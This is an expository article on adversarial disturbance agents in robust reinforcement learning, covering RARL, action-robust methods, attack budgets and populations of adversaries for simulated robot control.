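# Adversarial disturbance agents in robust reinforcement learning

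## Why train an agent to cause failures

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns a task by trial and error. Robust reinforcement learning aims to produce agents that still work when conditions differ from those in training, for example when a robot carries a heavier load than expected or the floor is slippery. One method trains the agent, called the protagonist, alongside a second learner that is rewarded only for making the protagonist do badly. This second learner, called the adversary or disturbance agent, may push on the robot's body, alter the commands sent to its motors, change the weight of its parts, or play against it as an opponent.

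At each time step an agent observes a state (for a robot, the angles and speeds of its joints) and takes an action (how hard to drive each motor). The environment then moves to a new state and yields a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions; these days it is usually a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish, and most methods count later rewards for less:

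$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ usually lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected return. Physical robots are slow, expensive and easy to break, so much of this training takes place in a simulator, which computes the next state from the equations of physics. The simulator's masses and friction coefficients never match the real ones exactly, so a policy that walks well in simulation may fall over in the real world.

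### Why a competent policy teaches little about failure

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom to stand, and counted a fall whenever its head dropped below a fixed height. After about 300,000 training episodes, the median of their five policies fell roughly once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who draws starting poses at random would need some 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more than the training took. A tester who stops at 10,000 episodes will see no falls about nine times in ten. When they compared 50 versions of the policy from different points in training, 36 had not fallen by the end of random testing, so the test could not rank those 36.

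Showing with reasonable confidence that a failure rate is below $\epsilon$ takes at least $1/\epsilon$ trials. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) estimates that a vehicle that drives as safely as a human would travel about $10^8$ miles on average between fatal events.

Rarity hurts training as well as testing. A learning algorithm estimates the direction in which to change the network by averaging over a batch of samples, and most samples from a competent policy are not safety-critical. On average, these samples contribute nothing to learning about safety, but they add noise to the estimate. In the journal version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng prove a bound on that noise. If a fraction $\rho$ of the samples is safety-critical, the variance of the ordinary estimate is at least $1/\rho$ times the variance of an estimate that uses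 only the critical samples. With $\rho = 10^{-6}$, the factor is a million. The proof assumes that the size of a sample's contribution does not depend on whether the sample is critical, which they expect to hold roughly at the start of training. A crash with a large penalty probably breaks this assumption and shrinks the factor, so the million is only an illustration. Rarity still increases the variance, and the problem gets worse as the policy becomes safer, because it generates fewer safety-critical samples to learn from.

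Falls are common early in training, when the policy is still bad, and the poses that led to them can be reused to test the finished policy. Uesato and colleagues restarted the finished humanoid from every pose that had once led to a fall. In the median case, this found a failure after 10,000 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For one policy it found none, although failures existed, because the policy had learned to handle those particular poses but still failed from others.

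Their own method trained a network on data from earlier, weaker versions of the policy to predict which starting poses lead to a fall. It then drew many poses from the usual distribution and ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk. The median number of episodes needed to find a first failure dropped to 33, which is the basic argument for searching for failures instead of waiting for them.

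### The game between protagonist and adversary

Unlike a search for bad starting poses, which ends when the episode begins, a disturbance agent acts throughout the episode. A two-player zero-sum Markov game models this interaction. At each step, the protagonist and the adversary both observe the state $s_t$. They then act simultaneously, with the protagonist choosing an action $a^1_t$ from its policy $\mu$ and the adversary choosing a disturbance $a^2_t$ from its policy $\nu$. The next state depends on both choices. The protagonist receives a reward $r_t$, and the adversary receives $-r_t$.

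This reward helps when failures are rare. An optimizer can learn almost nothing from a signal that records only whether the robot fell, because the robot almost never falls. The protagonist's ordinary reward usually varies from step to step, so the adversary can improve by causing a stumble long before it can cause a fall. However, an adversary may also collect reward by merely slowing the robot down, so a high score does not necessarily mean it has caused a failure that a safety engineer would care about.

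If one player's policy stays fixed, it becomes part of the environment, and the other player faces an ordinary one-player problem. The policy that solves this problem is the best response. Farina (2024) writes out this reduction in the lecture notes *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, where the rewards and transitions are those of the game, averaged over the fixed player's choices. A standard learning algorithm is therefore enough to train an adversary against a finished policy.

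A minimax policy is one whose worst result against any allowed adversary is as good as possible:

$$\mu^* = \arg\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu} R(\mu, \nu)$$

where $R(\mu,\nu)$ is the protagonist's expected return when the two policies meet. In rock, paper, scissors, any fixed choice loses every time to an opponent who knows it, while choosing each with probability one third guarantees an even result on average. The minimax policy is in this case random, and it is also timid, since it gives up the chance to punish an opponent who always plays rock. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), notes the same preference in general: the criterion favours a policy that can force a draw against anyone over one that wins heavily against some opponents and loses heavily to others. A robot trained this way may likewise walk more cautiously than it needs to on a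 calm day.

Lloyd Shapley introduced Markov games in 1953 and showed that in the two-player zero-sum case the order of commitment makes no difference:

$$\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu} R(\mu, \nu) = \min_{\nu} \max_{\mu} R(\mu, \nu)$$

The protagonist does no worse by announcing its policy first, as long as the policy may be random. Farina states this result for games with finitely many states and actions. Robots have continuous states, and a neural network can represent only some policies, so for other systems in the field the equation describes the goal of training but does not guarantee that training will reach it.

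Domain randomization, the main alternative to training with an adversary, trains the protagonist on randomly drawn masses and frictions, so the protagonist learns to do well on average, not necessarily in the worst case. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) similarly distinguishes robust reinforcement learning, which concerns the worst case, from work on generalization, which concerns average performance in new environments.

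### From H-infinity control to deep networks

Control engineers used the idea of a hostile disturbance before machine learning researchers did. Around 1980 they began to develop H-infinity methods for machines whose models they could not fully trust. They knew a model was wrong but not how, so they treated the whole error as an extra input controlled by an adversary. The controller must keep the ratio of the resulting deviations' energy to the disturbance's energy below a set level for every possible disturbance.

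Robust reinforcement learning can use an adversary to represent errors in a model because random noise is inadequate for this. Morimoto and Doya explain in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2000 conference paper followed by a journal article in 2005, that the disturbance a modelling error produces can be strongly correlated. If a pendulum is heavier than its model, for instance, the extra weight pulls it in the harmful direction, away from upright, every time it leans.

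Morimoto and Doya turned the H-infinity game into a learning method with an "actor-disturber-critic". The actor learns the control, the disturber learns the worst disturbance, and the critic estimates how well things will go from each state. An extra term in the reward penalizes the disturber for large disturbances. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that the controller has to swing up and balance. A robust controller and a standard one both learned the task with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. When these were raised to 3 kg and 0.3, the robust controller still swung the pendulum up and the standard one could not. On the original pendulum, the more cautious robust controller needed more swings than the standard one. The test used only one simulated pendulum, whose state consists of two numbers, so it showed that the idea could work but gave little evidence of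 how well it would work on more complex systems.

By then, Littman had brought Markov games from game theory into machine learning. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), he counts this as a main contribution of his 1994 paper. Control engineers meanwhile continued to develop H-infinity methods, as in *Off-policy reinforcement learning for H∞ control design* (Luo and colleagues, 2013).

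*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) scaled the approach to deep networks and five simulated bodies, training the protagonist and adversary in turn. Pinto and colleagues argue that nobody can list every way a simulator differs from the real world, but that many of the differences act like extra forces. High friction, for example, resembles a push at the point of contact against the direction of motion. They hypothesize that a policy that withstands all disturbances will also withstand changes of setting, such as moving from carpet to ice.

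Forces may not be able to stand in for every other kind of error. The adversary in the walking task could push only on the two feet, and a push on the foot is hard to use to imitate a sensor that reports late. In *Taming the Adversary*, which uses the same two-player game, Lee and Lee (2026) trained controllers for simulated pendulums against a force alone and then changed the masses. The robustness carried over, with a clear benefit on a double pendulum and a less pronounced one on a single pendulum.

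### Representative failures and quirks

An optimizer searches for failures that score well, however unlikely they are, unless the score accounts for likelihood. A failure it finds may be representative, occurring often enough in deployment to matter, or it may be a quirk of one policy or simulator that would rarely arise unless someone looked for it.

A search for good actions in a simulator can easily end up exploiting the simulator's mistakes. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026), a planner searches for action sequences that minimize an objective computed from the predictions of a learned simulator, a model that predicts the outcome of actions. Longer search cut this objective by a factor of 30 to 200 on three tasks, but on one of them, Wall, the true success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 28% after 60. Limiting the planner to actions within the range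 of the training data helped on Wall but not on another task, Cube, where the harmful plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. An adversary that searches for failures instead of successes in an imperfect simulator runs the same risk, and limiting the size of each disturbance will not remove it.

Four tests help to tell a representative failure from a quirk.

1. Can the disturbance occur? Pinto and colleagues point out that an adversary in a simulator can have "super-powers", such as changing the robot's mass or friction in an instant. These are useful for training but may produce failures that no floor or gust of wind could. Uesato and colleagues instead kept their search within the distribution of starting conditions on which the policy had trained.
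2. How likely is it? Finding a failure and estimating its probability are separate tasks. Every fall of the humanoid began from a permitted pose, and yet falls came once in 110,000 episodes. Whether that is often enough to matter depends on the harm: a company that weighs one crash against 100 million miles of faultless driving cannot ignore a crash rate of one in ten million miles. Good estimates must also cover every kind of failure, and for this reason *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) trains a family of search policies instead of a single one.
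3. Could any policy have coped? A strong enough adversary can always prevent the protagonist from doing its task, as Pinto and colleagues note, and the resulting failure reveals only how strong the adversary was. The H-infinity version has the same limit. Morimoto and Doya report that if the designer demands too much resistance to disturbance, the equations have no solution.
4. Does the failure recur with other policies or on a physical system? The method of Uesato and colleagues relies on weaker versions of a policy failing in ways related to the final one, and they concede that it is insufficient where the failures look nothing alike. *Where World Models Break* (2026) applies a milder form of the test to learned simulators: it counts prediction errors that are reproducible and that persist under nearby conditions.

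A policy's quirk still matters if a real opponent would look for it. Wind is not aimed at a robot's weaknesses, but a rival player or an attacker may search for the one push that topples it. Littman's 1994 experiments showed this difference in a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. He trained one policy by ordinary Q-learning (a standard method that estimates the value of each action) against a random player, and it won 99.4% of its games against such a player. He then held the policy fixed and trained a challenger to beat it. The policy won none of about 5,500 games against the challenger. It always made the same choice in the same position, and in that game every predictable attack has a perfect defence, which a random player almost never finds. A policy's exploitability is how badly it does against an adversary newly trained to beat it. Littman also trained two policies with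 the minimax criterion, which won 35% and 37.5% of their games against challengers trained to beat them. A true minimax policy would have broken even, and he attributed the shortfall to training that had not yet converged.

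## What the adversary is allowed to do, and how strongly

A disturbance can change what the agent observes, the action the agent sends, or the environment that carries the action out. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier work this way and supplies each kind of disturbance as a module for more than sixty test tasks. The designer of an adversary chooses one or more of these kinds and a budget that limits the size of the disturbance. These choices determine which real-world errors the training can cover.

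### Forces on the body

Pinto and colleagues had the adversary output a few numbers at each time step, which the simulator applied as forces at points chosen in advance. The five simulated bodies were a pole balanced on a cart and four robots that move in two dimensions.

| Body | What the protagonist drives | Where the adversary pushes | Numbers the adversary outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | the cart, along a line | centre of the pole | 2 |
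| Half-cheetah (two legs and a torso) | 6 joints | torso and both feet | 6 |
| Swimmer (three links in a thick fluid) | 2 joints | its centre | 3 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3 joints | foot | 2 |
| Walker (two legs) | 6 joints | both feet | 4 |

The simplest design gives the adversary the same controls as the protagonist, which Pinto and colleagues compare to a driving student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. Giving the adversary separate forces instead lets the designer target the robot's weak points.

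A force can represent wind, a shove or a collision, and sometimes a change in the floor. The hopper's adversary learned to push the foot upward while it was on the ground, which reduces friction because the floor's grip is proportional to the load pressing on it. With a friction coefficient of 1 and a load of 30 N, the floor can resist a sideways push of up to 30 N. An upward force of 10 N cuts this to 20 N, as if the coefficient had dropped to 0.67. While the foot was in the air, the adversary pushed horizontally against the hopper's motion.

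The pendulum's adversary pushed a tilted pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so that the pole would fall unless the cart sped up even more and risked running out of track. A push the other way would have been less effective, because the protagonist could have steadied the pole by slowing down. These attacks make physical sense, which is some evidence that they do not depend on faults in the simulator. However, Pinto and colleagues show such attacks for only two of the five bodies.

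The disturbances a force can represent depend on where it acts. A push on the foot is a poor substitute for a heavy load on the back, because the load bends every joint between the back and the ground. The size of the force also matters, but Pinto and colleagues do not report the maximum force their adversary could apply.

### A wrong mass expressed as a force

Suppose a simulator models a block as having a mass of 1 kg, but the real block has a mass of 1.2 kg. The controller pushes it with 2 N along a frictionless surface. The model predicts an acceleration of 2 m/s², while the real block accelerates at 2/1.2 = 1.667 m/s². To make the 1 kg model move like the real block, an extra force $d$ has to act on it, with $2 + d = 1 \times 1.667$, so $d = -0.333$ N. In general, for a modelled mass $\hat m$, a real mass $m$ and a push $u$:

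$$d = \left(\frac{\hat m}{m} - 1\right) u$$

In this example $d = -u/6$, so an adversary limited to 0.25 N can represent the error only when the controller pushes with 1.5 N or less. At 2 N, the required disturbance is about 0.33 N, which exceeds the limit.

The disturbance needed to represent a mass error grows with the protagonist's own push, so a fixed force budget covers the error only when the protagonist pushes gently. Equal errors in the two directions also require disturbances of different sizes. If the real block has a mass of 0.8 kg, a 2 N push requires a disturbance of +0.5 N, 1.5 times the size needed for the 1.2 kg block. Gravity makes the required disturbance much larger. Holding the 1.2 kg block in the air takes 11.8 N, and the disturbance must then be 1.96 N, which is the weight of the missing 0.2 kg and nearly eight times the budget.

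A bigger budget would cover the error, but it would also allow many other disturbances. An extra 0.2 kg always resists a change in the block's motion, but an adversary with a 2 N budget can push forward one moment and backward the next, which no block of constant mass would do. The protagonist then has to prepare for both, and some of the failures the adversary finds will not correspond to any wrong mass.

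### Disturbing the action

Instead of pushing on the body, an adversary can interfere with the commands to the motors. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two ways to do this, each with a single number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 as its budget. In the noisy version, the robot carries out a weighted average of the protagonist's action $b$ and the adversary's action $\bar b$:

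$$a = (1-\alpha)\, b + \alpha\, \bar b$$

In the probabilistic version, the protagonist's action usually goes through unchanged, but with probability $\alpha$ the adversary's action replaces it. If $\pi$ and $\bar\pi$ are the two policies, the action comes from the mixture

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\, \pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\, \bar\pi(a \mid s)$$

Tessler and colleagues relate replacement to an abrupt event such as a push, and the weighted average to a constant interfering force, such as the effect of a robot being heavier or lighter than expected.

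Suppose both players can push the block with −1 to 1 N, and the adversary's push has weight $\alpha = 0.1$ in the average. If the protagonist pushes with 1 N and the adversary with −1 N, the result is 0.8 N, and the 1 kg model accelerates like a 1.25 kg block pushed with 1 N. The model cannot match a lighter block at full push, because that would take more than 1 N and the average can never exceed 1 N. The adversary can therefore represent a somewhat heavier block at any push, but a lighter one only when the protagonist is not pushing hard.

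Replacement represents short events better than long ones. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an episode of 1,000 steps contains about 100 replaced actions, but each replacement is independent of the others. The probability that five replacements in a row start at a given step is 1 in 100,000, so a shove that lasts many steps hardly ever occurs in training.

The two versions also differ in whether the protagonist needs to randomize. Under replacement, only one player acts at each step, so the protagonist's best action does not depend on what the adversary would have done at that step. Tessler and colleagues prove that at least one optimal policy here is deterministic. Under averaging, the two actions combine, and the protagonist may have to randomize, as in rock, paper, scissors. Tessler and colleagues trained deterministic policies in both cases, though they acknowledge that this is not optimal under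 averaging.

The probability $\alpha$ also defines the set of environments in which the robot responds as commanded with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise responds as though it had received some other command. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) points out that this set is closely related to sets defined by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Replacing the command with probability $\alpha$ changes the probability of any next state by at most $\alpha$. A total variation set with the same limit also allows outcomes that the robot's own motors cannot produce.

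Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, add the adversary's action to the protagonist's without scaling the protagonist's down. Before adding, they clip each action to its own range, −1 to 1 for the protagonist and −0.25 to 0.25 for the adversary, so that any value outside the range becomes the nearest limit. Clipping only the sum would let the protagonist cancel the adversary. If the protagonist output 2 and the adversary −0.25, the sum of 1.75 would be clipped to 1, the same as without the adversary. With separate clipping, the result is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

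On the block, an adversary that can add or subtract up to a quarter of the protagonist's maximum force can reproduce the effect of any real mass from 0.8 to 1.33 kg, however hard the protagonist pushes. Physical differences are harder to reproduce this way on legged robots, because motors only move parts of the robot relative to each other. While a hopper is in the air, its motors cannot change the path of its centre of mass, but a gust of wind can. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary acting through the motors can represent only some physical systems, and that large changes in mass and friction are probably not among them.

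Their hopper tests fit this. They rescaled the friction of the floor and of individual body parts in eight combinations. In five of them, a protagonist trained against one adversary scored about 1,170 on average, compared with about 420 for one trained without an adversary. In the other three it scored about 500, slightly below the 560 of ordinary training. Domain randomization scored between 1,560 and 1,710 in all eight, although it had the advantage of training on the same range of friction values. Over a grid of changed masses and frictions, training against a single adversary did not improve on ordinary training (1,094 against 1,182). Pinto and colleagues had found large gains on similar tests, and Vinitsky and colleagues conjecture that the difference came from the forces Pinto's group had placed by hand on selected parts of the leg.

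Action adversaries also did poorly in other comparisons. In an earlier version of their 2026 paper, Lee and Lee tested two simulated robot arms under a force that stayed constant for a whole episode. Both of Tessler's methods did notably worse than the force-based ones on the harder task, where an arm pushes an object across a table. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the replacement method lacked robustness in its experiments. Both groups were proposing a rival method and may have tuned their own more carefully. In the original tests by Tessler and colleagues, both of their methods beat ordinary training on most simulated bodies when the mass changed.

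### Changing the simulator or the sensors

An adversary with access to the simulator's settings can change the mass or friction directly. A real mass of 1.2 kg is entered as 1.2 kg instead of being translated into a force, so it is correct for every push. Gu and colleagues let their adversary change gravity, wind and the robot's own shape within a set range around the normal values. For example, a torso's length can go from 0.3 to 0.5. The adversary can change only the parameters that someone included, so it can't loosen a joint if the simulator has no setting for looseness.

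How often the adversary may change a parameter matters as much as the range it may choose from. A robot that picks up a parcel carries the same extra weight until it puts the parcel down, but an adversary that may choose a new mass at every step can make a leg light at take-off and heavy on landing. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that allowing an independent choice for every state and action usually makes the attacks so hard that the resulting policies are too cautious. One remedy is to search for the single worst setting and hold it for the whole episode.

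An adversary that attacks observations replaces the true state in the policy's input with a false one close to it, which can stand for a noisy sensor, a delayed reading or a deliberate attack on the sensors. The robot's weight and the floor's friction stay the same, so robustness to false observations may be weak evidence of robustness to changes in physics. According to *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), most work on robust reinforcement learning nevertheless concerns false observations. In one of Gu and colleagues' modules, a large language model receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and outputs the false state.

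### What goes wrong at each extreme

With a budget of zero, adversarial training is ordinary training. With a small budget, the protagonist learns little from the disturbances because they barely change the states it visits. If the budget is so large that no policy can do the task, the reward no longer distinguishes good actions from bad ones. Schott and colleagues add that the protagonist can get stuck in a poor region of the state space.

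Tessler and colleagues may have run into this problem on the inverted pendulum, where their replacement method did worse than ordinary training. They suggest that an adversary with too large an $\alpha$ prevents the protagonist from balancing the pole at all. Another explanation they offer is that their settings, which they had tuned on the hopper, did not suit the pendulum. Their experiments do not separate these explanations.

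The same budget can be too small in one place and too large in another. Schott and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a narrow bridge. On open ground, the robot can still succeed when the adversary corrupts nearly everything it senses, because it has room to recover. On the bridge, the same disturbance makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the robot trains. If another route is only slightly worse, strong attacks near the bridge teach the robot to go around. If the bridge is the only route, the attacks have to be weak enough for the robot to get across.

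A designer cannot tell from the training score whether a budget is right. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a protagonist may score high because its adversary was weak, and that a low score may mean the protagonist is bad, not that the adversary is good. They therefore chose their training settings by performance on a set of changed masses and frictions, and held back different friction changes for the final test. A budget chosen this way suits the changes the designer tested, and the held-back tests show whether it also suits others.

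### Whether more force means a lower percentile

Pinto and colleagues describe the force limit as a kind of risk setting. They start from conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction $q$ of environments:

$$\rho_{\text{RC}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho \mid \rho \le Q_q(\rho)\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the policy's return in an environment drawn at random, and $Q_q(\rho)$ is the value that a fraction $q$ of these returns do not exceed. The paper then replaces $q$ with the adversary's strength and claims that a stronger adversary makes the method optimize for lower percentiles.

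An adversary with a larger budget can do everything one with a smaller budget can, so a policy's worst-case return can only stay the same or fall as the budget grows. Calculating a percentile, however, requires a probability for each environment, and the method specifies only which forces are possible, not how likely they are.

Against a push of 1.5 N, an adversary with 0.25 N can make the block move like one of any mass up to 1.2 kg. Suppose that heavier blocks are always worse for the controller. If the masses in one factory are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.3 kg, 20% of its blocks are heavier than 1.2 kg. If the masses in another factory follow a normal distribution around 1 kg with a standard deviation of 0.1 kg, only about 2% are. The same force limit thus corresponds to the 20th percentile of performance in one factory and about the 2nd percentile in the other. The percentile also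 changes within an episode, because the heaviest mass the adversary can imitate is 1.33 kg when the protagonist pushes with 1 N and 1.14 kg when it pushes with 2 N. Some sequences of forces match no mass, so they fall outside the distribution.

The percentile graphs in Pinto and colleagues' 2017 paper show 50 policies trained from different random starting points and ranked by score, so the percentiles reflect luck in training, not the range of environments. A stronger adversary also does not always produce a more robust policy. When Tessler and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 for the replacement method, performance on changed masses was best between 0.1 and 0.15 and got worse on either side. The force limit is better understood as a setting for caution, and nobody has calibrated its scale. A designer who wants a particular percentile has to state a distribution over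 masses and frictions and sample from it, as the earlier method EPOpt does.

### How recent work sets the budget

Much recent work takes its attack budgets from earlier papers. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for each of its simulated robots so that the results remain comparable. It tests each policy against three kinds of learned attack, training new attackers for every policy, and reports the policy's worst result across the three. Reusing budgets makes it possible to rank methods, but it does not connect the budgets to the errors of any real sensor.

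A budget for false observations also doesn't specify how the adversary divides it among the sensors. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares an attack that concentrates on the most important parts of the state with two that spread the disturbance evenly. The concentrated attack did more damage at every budget, especially at moderate and high ones. Evaluations with the same nominal budget can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

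Lee and Lee set their force ranges by hand for each task. In the earlier version of their paper, the force on the fingertip of a two-joint arm ranged from −1 to 1 in each direction, and the force on the wrist of the pushing arm from −0.5 to 0.5. In the later version, the training objective also discourages large disturbances, and one test uses a force outside the adversary's training range. On the double pendulum, their controller still had the lowest cost of the methods compared.

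Schott and colleagues adjust the budget from state to state instead. They require that an attack leave a share $\kappa$ of the reward at stake within reach:

$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a) \ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \kappa \left( Q_{\text{normal}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) \right)$$

The three $Q$ values are the best returns still achievable after taking action $a$ in state $s$ under the given attack, the worst allowed attack, and no attack, respectively. If the normal value is 100 and the worst is 20, then $\kappa = 0.3$ means that an attack must leave a return of at least 44 achievable. The attack must therefore be weak on the bridge but can be strong on open ground. In practice, one component chooses the direction of the disturbance and another chooses its size, using a network that estimates the expected return at each size.

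The share $\kappa$ also sets how readily the protagonist will take a detour. The protagonist prefers a safer route roughly when the gain in the worst case exceeds $\kappa/(1-\kappa)$ times the loss in normal conditions, or 0.43 times the loss for $\kappa = 0.3$. In a small grid world with a large budget, the standard worst-case method avoided the path to the goal, while the modified one reached the goal. With neural networks, Schott and colleagues report that training with intermediate values of $\kappa$ produced policies that handled a wider range of disturbance sizes than training at one fixed size or at random sizes, and that still did well without disturbance. The rule removes attacks that no policy could survive, but it may still allow physically impossible ones.

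The adversary's force budget can also come from the robot's physical limits. *FALCON* (2025) trains a humanoid robot to walk and handle objects while external forces act on its hands, with a training schedule that accounts for the torque limits of its joints. If a shoulder motor can deliver at most 50 N·m and the arm reaches out half a metre, the robot can resist a downward force of at most 100 N at the hand, and training with more would only produce failures that no controller could prevent. The torque limit therefore caps the budget, but how often the robot will meet forces near that cap depends on where it works.

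## Training the two agents together, with one adversary or several

When the protagonist and the adversary both learn, each one's environment changes whenever the other improves, because each is part of the other's environment. Pinto and colleagues handled this by training the two in turns. Their algorithm, Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), became the usual baseline for later work, including attempts to replace the single adversary with a group.

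### Taking turns

Both policies start as neural networks with random weights. Training then repeats two phases.

1. The adversary's weights stay fixed. The two players act together in a batch of simulated episodes, and a standard learning algorithm updates the protagonist to raise its reward. This happens $N_\mu$ times, with fresh episodes each time.
2. The protagonist's weights stay fixed. The two act together in new episodes, and the same algorithm updates the adversary to lower the protagonist's reward. This happens $N_\nu$ times.

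The training algorithm records the state, both agents' actions and the reward at every step of each episode. Each update uses only the learning player's actions and rewards. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much a single update can change a policy.

A fixed adversary would be simpler, but the protagonist could overfit by learning to counter only that adversary's pushes. Pinto and colleagues compare a learning adversary to hard-example mining, in which a classifier trains on the examples that are hardest for it to classify. Solving the game exactly at each step would remove the need to train the agents in turns, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of available actions.

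Training the two agents in turns does not guarantee a minimax policy. Each phase ends after a set number of updates, whether or not the learner has found its best response, and the agents may keep adapting to each other without converging.

### What one adversary added in 2017

The experiments used five bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies from different random seeds. Both RARL and the baseline, TRPO with no adversary, trained for 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the others. If one RARL iteration includes both training phases, RARL simulated at least twice as much experience as the baseline, which may account for some of its gains.

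The scores of the best policy from each method, tested without any disturbance, were as follows.

| Task | TRPO alone | RARL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1000 | 1000 | none |
| Half-cheetah | 5093 | 5444 | +7% |
| Walker | 5418 | 5854 | +8% |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 | −1% |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 | −1% |

RARL shows no gain on this measure in two of the four harder tasks. The average over all 50 policies was higher with RARL on all four, and on the hopper the scores also varied much less from run to run. The best hopper policies were equally good with and without the adversary, so its contribution there was to make bad training runs rarer. This matters because many ordinary runs fail. Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of runs on the walker produce a stable gait. The pushes may take the robot into states it would otherwise seldom reach, but the experiments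 do not test this.

In one test of robustness, Pinto and colleagues held each finished policy fixed and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL policies did better than the baseline policies, which the researchers attribute to RARL's training against similar adversaries. The new adversary pushed on the same points of the body as the old one, so the result is little evidence of robustness to other kinds of disturbances.

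The tests with changed physics are closer to deployment, because no adversary acts in them and the changes did not occur in training. Pinto and colleagues varied the mass of the pendulum's pole and of the torso of the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, but left out the swimmer because its performance hardly depends on mass. RARL policies kept more of their reward than the baseline policies as the mass moved away from its training value. They also did better with changed friction on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, and with most combinations of changed mass and friction on the half-cheetah and hopper. The hopper's friction result is consistent with its adversary having learned to lift the foot, which reduces its grip. The paper compares RARL only with ordinary training, so it does not show whether training with randomly varied masses and frictions would have worked as well.

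### Why one adversary may not be enough

Training against one adversary can make a policy less robust, which Vinitsky and colleagues explain with the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north in that state. When the wind stops, the robot still leans north and may fall over.

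Reinforcement learning for robots typically uses policies that output the mean and spread of a bell curve, from which the simulator draws an action at each step. If the adversary controls the wind with such a policy, a small spread makes the wind predictable, while a large spread makes it change direction from step to step and mostly cancel out. If every gust moves the robot by 1 cm, 100 gusts from the north move it by 1 m, but 100 gusts in random directions typically move it by about 10 cm. The protagonist therefore never prepares for a strong wind that lasts the whole episode and could come from either side.

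The adversary needs what game theorists call a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over policies from which a player draws one before play begins. A pure strategy is a single policy. Suppose the robot can lean north, lean south or walk slowly upright, with these rewards:

| | Wind from the north | Wind from the south |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 |
| Walk slowly upright | 7 | 7 |

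Against either wind alone, the best response is to lean into it, which earns 10. Against an adversary that picks a side at random before each episode, leaning earns 5 on average and walking upright earns 7. Walking upright is also the minimax policy, but training against an adversary that always chooses the same side rewards leaning more.

In general, the problem is to find the best distribution $p$ over protagonist policies against the worst distribution $q$ over adversary policies:

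$$\max_{p} \min_{q} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim p,\ \nu \sim q}\left[R(\mu, \nu)\right]$$

According to Vinitsky and colleagues, most earlier work replaced this with a search for one $\mu$ and one $\nu$. In the wind game, the protagonist can then guarantee 7 if it commits first, but can earn 10 if the adversary commits first to one wind. RARL's first phase resembles the second case because the protagonist trains against a temporarily fixed adversary.

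To see whether real training runs overfit in this way, Vinitsky and colleagues trained several protagonist-adversary pairs, each from a different seed, and then ran each protagonist for 20 episodes against the adversary from every seed. A minimax policy should be robust to all of them. The protagonists trained against a single adversary each scored well against their own and very badly against those from other seeds. The usual score at the end of training would not have revealed this, because it comes from playing against the protagonist's own adversary.

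The swapped adversaries had learned to defeat other protagonists, not the policy they then defeated. That policy had adapted to one opponent's behavior, and a different opponent within the same limits was enough to break it. Surviving every swap is weaker evidence of robustness than failing one is of its absence, because the policy may still fail against an adversary trained specifically to beat it.

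### A population of adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues replaced the single adversary with a population, in a method called RAP. Each episode uses one adversary, picked at random with equal probability. After a batch of episodes, proximal policy optimization (PPO, a standard algorithm similar to TRPO) updates all the policies together rather than in turns, and each adversary learns only from the episodes in which it acted. The adversaries differ because they start from different random weights and train on different episodes, and the reward does not encourage further differences.

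In the wind game, if every adversary blows from the north, the protagonist learns to lean north. Any adversary that then switches to blowing from the south gains a lot. Once some adversaries blow from each side, the protagonist's best response is to walk upright.

Each update used 100,000 simulated steps regardless of population size, so each adversary learned from about 33,000 steps in a population of three and about 9,000 in a population of eleven. Protagonists trained against three adversaries did well in the swap test against adversaries from any seed. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that weak adversaries would produce the same pattern. They argue that the improvement is real because these protagonists also did better when masses and frictions changed.

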